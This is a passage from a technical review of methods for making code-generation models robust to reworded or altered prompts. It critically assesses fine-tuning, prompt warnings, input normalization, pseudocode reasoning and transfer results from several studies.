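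One MBPP task shows the kind of failure that CodeFort fixed. The function must return true if all numbers in a list are different. The prompt ends with a correct test for this, `if len(data) == len(set(data)):`, followed by an inserted `if False:` block containing `return True`. The model trained on ordinary code continued with `return False`, which reverses the answer, while the CodeFort model wrote `return True`.

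Compared with training on ordinary code, CodeFort changed pass@1 on unaltered prompts only slightly, lowering it by 1.7 points for the largest model and 1.3 for the middle one, and raising it by 1 point for the smallest. Training on paired examples also requires twice as much memory.

Among the methods borrowed from classifiers, logit pairing helped a little. Contrastive learning had made some earlier code models more robust, but in its standard form it did almost nothing here, raising the smallest model's Robust Pass from 7.5% to 7.8%. This method averages the model's internal representation over a whole program, then pulls the averages for the original and altered versions together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is too coarse for a model that must choose the right next token after every prefix.

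They didn't test adversarial training because they judged that it would take too much compute. They estimated that running CodeAttack on a 4,096-token example would take at least 4,096 forward passes. That is a good reason not to use CodeAttack, but a gradient-based search needs far fewer passes, and adversarial training with DAMP only tripled code2vec's training time. It's still unknown whether adversarial training would work on generators.

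### Fine-tuning on altered task descriptions

CodeFort's gains on docstrings were small, so a natural next step is to train on altered descriptions alone. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using about 30,000 coding instructions. They made nine kinds of change, three each to characters (such as typos), words (such as synonyms) and sentences (such as a change of tense). The table gives average pass@1 on 161 HumanEval problems, with CodeLlama counted twice because they trained it at two levels of numerical precision.

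| Prompts | Original models | Fine-tuned on unaltered data | Fine-tuned on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Altered | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement on altered prompts came from ordinary fine-tuning. Altering the training data raised scores on altered prompts by half a percentage point on average, which is less than one problem in 161, and lowered scores on unaltered prompts by one point. CodeLlama benefited most, rising from 25.4% to 29.3% on altered prompts at full precision. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 45.2% to 42.4%, and the other three models changed by less than half a point.

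Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they measure robustness by the relative drop, which fell from 12.8% to 8.2% on average. This drop can shrink because the score on unaltered prompts has fallen. After training on altered data, StarCoderBase-1B solved fewer problems with unaltered prompts (20.2%, down from 21.3%) and with altered ones (17.7%, down from 17.9%), yet its relative drop fell from 16% to 12%.

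The original models' drop to 6% is also suspicious. StarCoderBase-1B fell from 15.3% to 3.4% when the description was only changed in tense or translated into another language and back. In ReCode, CodeGen-16B-mono lost at most 2% of its score when the tense changed. Some other difference between the two sets of prompts, perhaps in their layout, may have lowered the scores of models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned on instructions. If so, the 20-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it makes models more robust to rewording.

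To find out which changes are worth training on, they fine-tuned separate copies of each model. These are the pass@1 scores for StarCoderBase-1B, in percent:

| Changes in the training data | Unaltered prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes | All kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
| Words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
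| Sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| All kinds | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.7 |

Of the altered training sets, the mixture gave the best results on every kind of altered prompt except sentence changes, where it came second. Its only clear gain over unaltered data was 2.3 points on character changes. Judging by relative drop across all the models, the paper ranks character changes and mixtures as the most useful training data and sentence changes as the least. The ranking for this model is quite different when judged by problems solved. Training on character changes lowered the score on everything except character changes, and training on sentence changes did little harm anywhere.

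The paper also recommends altering 50% to 70% of the training examples. Doubling the training set to about 60,000 examples reduced the relative drop further for four of the six versions, but tripling it mostly didn't help further. All the models are small, and preliminary results in Java and C++ were notably worse than in Python.

### Warnings in the prompt

A warning needs no training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* tried one against DegradePrompter, its own attack, which adds up to three lines of distracting code or comments to a problem. The warning tells the model that the problem may contain misleading code or statements, and that it should ignore them and solve the problem in the docstring. A reminder follows at the end of the prompt. The study measures how much of the lost accuracy comes back:

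$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{pass@1 with attack and warning} - \text{pass@1 with attack}}{\text{pass@1 without attack} - \text{pass@1 with attack}}$$

| Model | Recovery, HumanEval | Recovery, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 52% | −4% |
| OctoCoder 15B | 21% | 16% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 17% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B | 79% | 38% |
| Phind 34B | 102% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 74% |
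| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 55% |

Across the study's twelve models, recovery averaged 57% on HumanEval and 33% on MBPP. The weaker models gained least, perhaps because heeding the warning depends on how well a model follows instructions. GPT-4o's 64% recovery on HumanEval means little because the attack had lowered its score by only 2.5 points.

The study doesn't report how the warning affects unattacked prompts. The warning could do harm, since a model told to ignore distractions might ignore a real requirement. It could also improve prompts in general, in which case part of the "recovery" has nothing to do with the attack. Phind's 102%, slightly better than its score without any attack, would fit that explanation.

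Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, warned models that the description might contain noise, such as flipped capitals, swapped letters or synonyms, and told them to work out the intended behaviour. On 210 difficult Python problems without noise, this raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 from 26.2% to 32.4%. So a warning doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but any test of one needs unaltered prompts as a control. With altered descriptions, the warning also made scores more stable overall.

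Both warnings describe the exact changes used in the test. A developer who doesn't know what will be wrong with the next prompt can't write such a specific warning.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to convert each prompt x to a standard form N(x) before giving it to the generator. If N(x′) = N(x) for every allowed variant x′, the generator receives the same text for all of them, and if it always picks its most likely next token, it will write the same program each time. Its accuracy could still be poor, but it would no longer depend on which variant the user typed.

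No normalization step N can convert all programs with the same behavior to the same form while keeping programs with different behavior distinct. If one could, comparing N(A) with N(B) would determine whether any two programs A and B are equivalent, which no algorithm can do. Normalization can be easy for a limited set of changes. An automatic formatter removes most differences in spacing and line breaks, and numbering local variables in order of appearance removes differences in their names.

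Few studies seem to have tested this approach directly on generators, but experiments done for other purposes suggest where it would work. Formatting looks the most promising. For example, a cleaning step could strip the trailing newline that made Zheng and colleagues' token model fail. However, formatters usually need code that parses, and a half-written function may not parse.

Removing dead code works for a branch behind `if False:`, which an ordinary compiler would also discard. It can fail when the condition is always false for a less obvious reason. A cleaning step could also delete code the programmer needs, such as an empty function they want the model to fill in.

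Names are harder, because nothing in the code records what a renamed variable used to be called, and a tool that guesses may choose a misleading name. Neutral placeholders such as `var1` look safer, since they did far less harm than names from unrelated code in the code completion experiment by Shen and colleagues. Replacing every name with a placeholder would therefore reduce accuracy a little on well-named code but avoid a large loss on badly named code. The tool would have to restore the original names afterwards, and it couldn't change names that other files or the tests rely on. In a whole repository, the words of a bug report would also no longer match the names in the code they refer to.

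English descriptions have no standard form. A spelling checker can fix typos if it leaves identifiers alone, but having a language model tidy up the whole description is risky, because most models scored lower on HumanEval when given GPT-4o's "improved" descriptions.

*SemRep* (2026) trains a model on meaning-preserving transformations of code. It suggests that the model could then convert unusual code to a standard form itself as it works, or learn to treat the two forms as equivalent.

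### Reasoning before writing code

A model that first works out what a task requires might be less affected by the task's wording. To test this, Liu and colleagues had models write pseudocode before the program and compared the results with those of models that wrote only the program. They used the 210 difficult MHPP problems mentioned above and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench, which has longer and more realistic descriptions.

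On unaltered prompts, pseudocode often lowered pass@1. On MHPP, pass@1 fell from 17% to 8% for CodeLlama-13B, from 25% to 21% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and from 55% to 49% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 26% to 28% for Qwen2.5-Coder. On BigCodeBench, it rose from 7% to 10% for DeepSeek-Coder. Overall, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.71). GPT-5 mini can already reason before it answers, so its result shows the effect of adding pseudocode, not of reasoning itself.

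They then altered the descriptions in seven ways. The table shows the average size of the change in score, up or down, as a percentage of the original score.

| Change to the description | Program only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped capitals | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Swapped letters | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Replaced letters | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Added synonyms | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Replacement by synonyms | 16.3 | 8.0 |
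| Different word endings | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Translation and back | 10.3 | 6.4 |

The paper prints the second 8.0 as "8028", apparently 8.028 without its decimal point. The two ways of answering have almost the same average over the seven changes, about 13%. Pseudocode seems to help with synonyms and translation, which change the words but leave a sentence that reads normally, and to hurt with misspellings and wrong word endings.

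That pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek-Coder solved only about 22 of the 298 BigCodeBench tasks without pseudocode, so gaining or losing three tasks by chance would change its score by 14%. The largest figure in the table is for changes to word endings, which were among the mildest docstring changes in ReCode. Some of the paper's tests find highly significant differences between the two ways of answering (p below 10⁻¹⁰ for Qwen2.5-Coder on BigCodeBench). But these tests count the seven changes as separate evidence, although all seven are compared with the same score on the unaltered prompts. If that score was high by chance, every change would appear harmful.

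Liu and colleagues also looked for the point where each answer starts to go wrong, by recording the model's uncertainty about each token and finding the first sharp rise. When the model wrote only the program, this rise usually came in the first tenth of the answer. When it wrote pseudocode first, the rise came later, often near the switch from pseudocode to code or near the first keyword, such as `def` or `for`.

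The model hesitates at these points, but it doesn't necessarily make its mistakes there, and the study doesn't establish where errors begin. Uncertainty early in the answer was barely related to whether the program failed, with correlations of at most 0.19, none of them significant. None of the seven changes significantly moved the first rise in uncertainty. The researchers also sorted altered answers by whether the reasoning had become longer, become simpler, or split between several interpretations, but these categories were only very weakly related to success (Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.094).

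Its main example has a similar gap. The task is to schedule jobs, each with a start time and a length. Given the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a program that puts all the jobs in a queue ordered by length. When some letters in the description changed case, it wrote one that simulates a clock and chooses among the jobs that have already arrived. The reasoning clearly changed, but both programs look wrong as printed. The first ignores start times, and the second never removes a finished job from its list, so it would run forever.

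The robustness tests cover only models with about 7 billion parameters, and short pseudocode is very different from the long reasoning of current frontier models. Frontier models are often more robust, as GPT-5's results in *TREAT* suggest, but they also differ from older models in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Do the gains carry over to new kinds of change?

CodeFort's tests can't show whether the gains extend to new kinds of change, because the models were trained on the same kinds that ReCode then tested. ReCode's dead code is easy to recognise, and a model could learn to skip it without getting better at ignoring irrelevant code in general. Zhang and colleagues expect the gains to extend to other benchmarks because they trained on real programs, but another benchmark could still use the same kinds of change.

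Liu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B on one level of change and testing it on the others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored up to 3.2 points lower in four of the six combinations and less than a point higher in the other two. Some gains did transfer between closely related changes. Training on typos or swapped letters raised the score on random capitals from 14.8% to about 16%, as much as training on random capitals did. Each of these differences amounts to a few problems, so they are only suggestive.

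General improvements may carry over better than specific ones. Further training on ordinary code, without altered examples, raised the Robust Pass of the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen from 13.7% to 20.2%, although it hardly helped with dead code. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained to read raw bytes also lost little performance under format changes, although they weren't specially trained on them.

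Methods for making generated code secure also train or steer a model on some prompts and rely on the effect lasting on others, so they provide another test. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts for three of these methods. SVEN puts learned vectors in front of the prompt to push the model towards secure code, and SafeCoder fine-tunes the model. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write code, scans it for weaknesses, and repairs the code and prompt until the scan finds none. Many of the alterations change the request, such as turning "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". Two kinds, rephrasing a comment as a beginner's question and inserting dead code, are meant to preserve it.

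The beginner's question lowered the share of programs that a scanner rated secure, by about 9 points from 93.7% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 86.3% for SafeCoder. PromSec's share rose from 88% to 90%, and to between 91% and 98% with dead code. Tessa and colleagues suggest that it rose because harder inputs put PromSec through more rounds of repair. But PromSec repairs code until it passes a scanner, and the scanner used here, Bandit, also supplied the score, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

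A scanner can also rate a program secure when the program doesn't work. On CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose tests check both function and security, the scanner CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure when the prompts were unaltered. Only 13.3% passed the tests, and 60% didn't work at all. For SVEN, 66.3% were rated secure and 5.8% passed; for SafeCoder, 64.8% and 3.0%. Because so few programs passed even with unaltered prompts, the scanner's ratings are little help in judging whether a model still writes secure, working code when the prompt is reworded. The beginner's question cut SafeCoder's CodeQL rating on this benchmark to 37.3%, but tasks for which the model wrote nothing also lower the rating, so part of that fall may come from missing programs rather than insecure ones.
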